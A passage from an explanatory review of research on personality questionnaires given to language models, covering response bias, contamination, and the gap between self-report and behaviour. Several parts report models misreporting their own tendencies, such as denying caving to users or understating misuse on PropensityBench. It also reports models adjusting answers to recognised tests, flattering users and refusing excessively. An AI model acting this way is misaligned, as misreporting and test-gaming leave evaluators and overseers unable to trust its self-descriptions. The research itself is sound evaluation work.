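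The bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Researchers often check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to the items rise and fall together. Meyer and colleagues calculated it for models' answers to 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 when all or nearly all items pointed the same way, which psychologists would ordinarily take as evidence of a coherent trait, but it was negative when the items were balanced between the two directions.

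This method, like the usual checks on questionnaire data, fails to detect a model that evades every item by answering 3, the midpoint, because it assigns such a model an average trait level and no bias. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equations don't account for a tendency to choose the midpoint.

### Bias where refusals are rare

Huang's study of moral dilemmas directly compared bias with refusals. Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate request, whether they opposed it. If a model treats these questions as opposites, its probabilities of answering "yes" to each should add up to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, they added up to about 0.09 when "yes" was printed first, because the model nearly always answered "no" to either question.

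Huang reports that the largest biases occurred where fewer than 1 per cent of replies were refusals, and that models with many refusals showed small biases. But a low refusal rate did not guarantee usable data. The program could not read 19 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to these yes/no questions, so the figure of 0.09 is based on incomplete data.

GPT-5.6-Luna is a cleaner case because the program could read every reply. With reasoning off, the model showed almost no bias on the ordinary yes/no questions. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied the letters' meanings and their order. The model favoured the affirmative verdict whatever the label, and its probabilities of approving and opposing the same action, averaged over these arrangements, added up to 1.42.

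Even this result depended on the wording. Huang's two questions differed by a single verb, "approve" or "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question, the excess of 0.42 shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the intervals included zero. These were moral questions, not personality items, so the sizes may not carry over. But the results do show that a model can give a readable answer to every question while its answers contradict each other.

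### Recognising what the item measures

A model may also answer consistently because it recognises the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised questionnaire items, had learned how the items are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. It concluded that most of the models were contaminated with widely used inventories, including the BFI and the Short Dark Triad.

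A model may not need to know a questionnaire to recognize what it measures, because many items make the trait obvious. Song and colleagues rewrote established items to make the trait less obvious, and models then answered items about the same trait less consistently. This suggests that some of the consistency on the original items came from models recognizing the trait and giving the answer that suits an assistant.

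A model that recognises a trait should agree with the forward-worded items and disagree with the reverse-worded ones. This can still be consistent with Meyer and colleagues' finding, because they measured differences *between* models. If most models recognise agreeableness and claim a similar amount of it, that shared claim adds little to the differences, and bias can account for most of them.

Song and colleagues found little agreement between models' questionnaire profiles and the replies those models were likely to give users. To check whether this comparison was fair, they also tested people, who rated a reply as closer to their own thinking when it matched their questionnaire profile. The weak agreement in models therefore can't be explained by the two measures being unrelated.

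### A questionnaire written for language models

One possible defence of self-report is that models can describe themselves accurately, but human questionnaires ask about the wrong things. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the study with almost no refusals.

Contreras started with 12 kinds of behaviour that research suggests vary between models, including flattery, excessive refusal and unrequested elaboration. For each, he wrote 20 statements for models to rate, about half of them reverse-worded, and five scenarios with four options each. The statements use phrases such as "I tend to" and avoid "I feel".

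He then derived traits from the answers by looking for groups of statements whose scores rose and fell together across the 25 models in half of the runs, and checking that the same groups appeared in the other half. He kept 100 of the 240 statements, in five groups that he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each group, and none was clearly related to a Big Five trait.

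To see how the models behaved, he sent each of them 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The panel's ratings of the tested models correlated moderately with the language models' ratings, at 0.51 on average.

The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings.

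| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |

Guardedness is the most informative row because human raters were more consistent about it than about any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The result for verbosity looks better, but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and the models' claims about their verbosity barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

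Noise in the human ratings cannot explain correlations this low. Contreras estimated that accurate self-reports could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 with those ratings. He used only four requests to test each trait, so he may have missed situations in which the self-descriptions hold. Even so, the scores revealed little about how the models behaved, although the models answered every item, the items were designed for them, and internal consistency was high.

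His results also complicate the case for replacing self-description with scenarios. The models' rankings on scenario items were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same kind of behaviour (average correlation −0.07). Switching formats can therefore change which model ranks highest, as well as how many items the models answer.

### Denial and refusal

A model can also avoid a question about bad behaviour by denying the behaviour. If it strongly disagrees with "I like to get revenge on authorities", the scorer records a 1, which counts as a valid answer and makes the model look safer. If it replies that an AI has no such wishes and picks no option, the scorer records a blank, which counts against the test.

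In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under various conditions, then compared the predictions with measured rates in nine behavioural tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Llama-3.3-70B denied that it would ever do this, predicting 0 per cent for every subject, although it gave way more often in some subjects than in others.

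If a model gives way 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time in three subjects but predicts zero for all three, it understates the behaviour by 30 percentage points on average. Its predictions don't vary, so the correlation is undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero. If the model declined to predict, there would be no estimate to mislead readers.

Across the nine tests, the average correlation between direct self-report and behaviour was 0.04. The models almost always denied the behaviour on two tests, the one for giving way and PropensityBench, which measures misuse under pressure. On PropensityBench they understated their rates of misuse by an average of 42 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all frontier models, showed no detectable advantage in reporting their own tendencies accurately.

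Denial explains only part of the failure. When models had to say which of two situations would more often lead to the behaviour, they could not deny it in every case, and the correlation rose to 0.22. It reached 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions before predicting their own rates. But asking them the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Whatever accuracy the answers have seems to come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which doesn't help tell one model from another.

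If a developer trained a model to answer "strongly disagree" to items it used to refuse, its refusal rate would drop and its Dark Triad scores would improve, even if it treated users exactly as before. The low sadism scores in Shao and colleagues' study could be accurate or could be denials of this kind, and we would need to measure the models' behaviour to find out.

### The case for stable profiles

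Some researchers consider the profiles meaningful. *AI Psychometrics* argues that models inevitably pick up traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the human writing they learn from, and that standard inventories can serve as diagnostic tools. Fedorinina and colleagues found coherent and relatively stable profiles, with personality traits more stable than measures of psychological symptoms. They did not compare the profiles with behaviour, and they concede that doing so could strengthen the interpretation.

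Shao and colleagues could identify models from their answers, so the profiles are not random. But this is also compatible with Meyer and colleagues' account, because the response biases were stable within models too, and a model that reliably tends to agree is easy to recognise. The extraversion scale of the IPIP markers is evenly balanced, so such a bias should largely cancel out of a complete trait score, which makes differences on that scale harder to dismiss as bias. Shao and colleagues claim to have found reproducible patterns of response, not inner personalities, and they call the construct validity of human instruments for models "provisional".

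Huang's results give some evidence that models have stable dispositions, at least on moral questions. Ratings of the same dilemma in 24 different forms agreed fairly well, and they closely matched the decisions that models stated in free text, with a median correlation of 0.87. Other formats could recover a fairly steady judgement that the yes/no format had hidden.

The best evidence that self-reports can predict behaviour comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that even in people, the Big Five predicts specific behaviour only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They therefore also asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, then gave them that task in the same conversation. For example, they asked models how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a gambling game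 before having them play it.

These specific self-reports had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across three tasks, which tested risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure. That is within the range found in people. The most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, stronger self-reported intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers.

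The models could see their earlier answers while doing the task, so they may just have been staying consistent with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour largely disappeared for social pressure but remained for honesty and implicit bias. A developer could perhaps use specific questions to anticipate some kinds of behaviour, after checking each kind separately. But the correlations compare one model's answers under different prompts and settings, so they do not show that the model with the higher score behaves more honestly.
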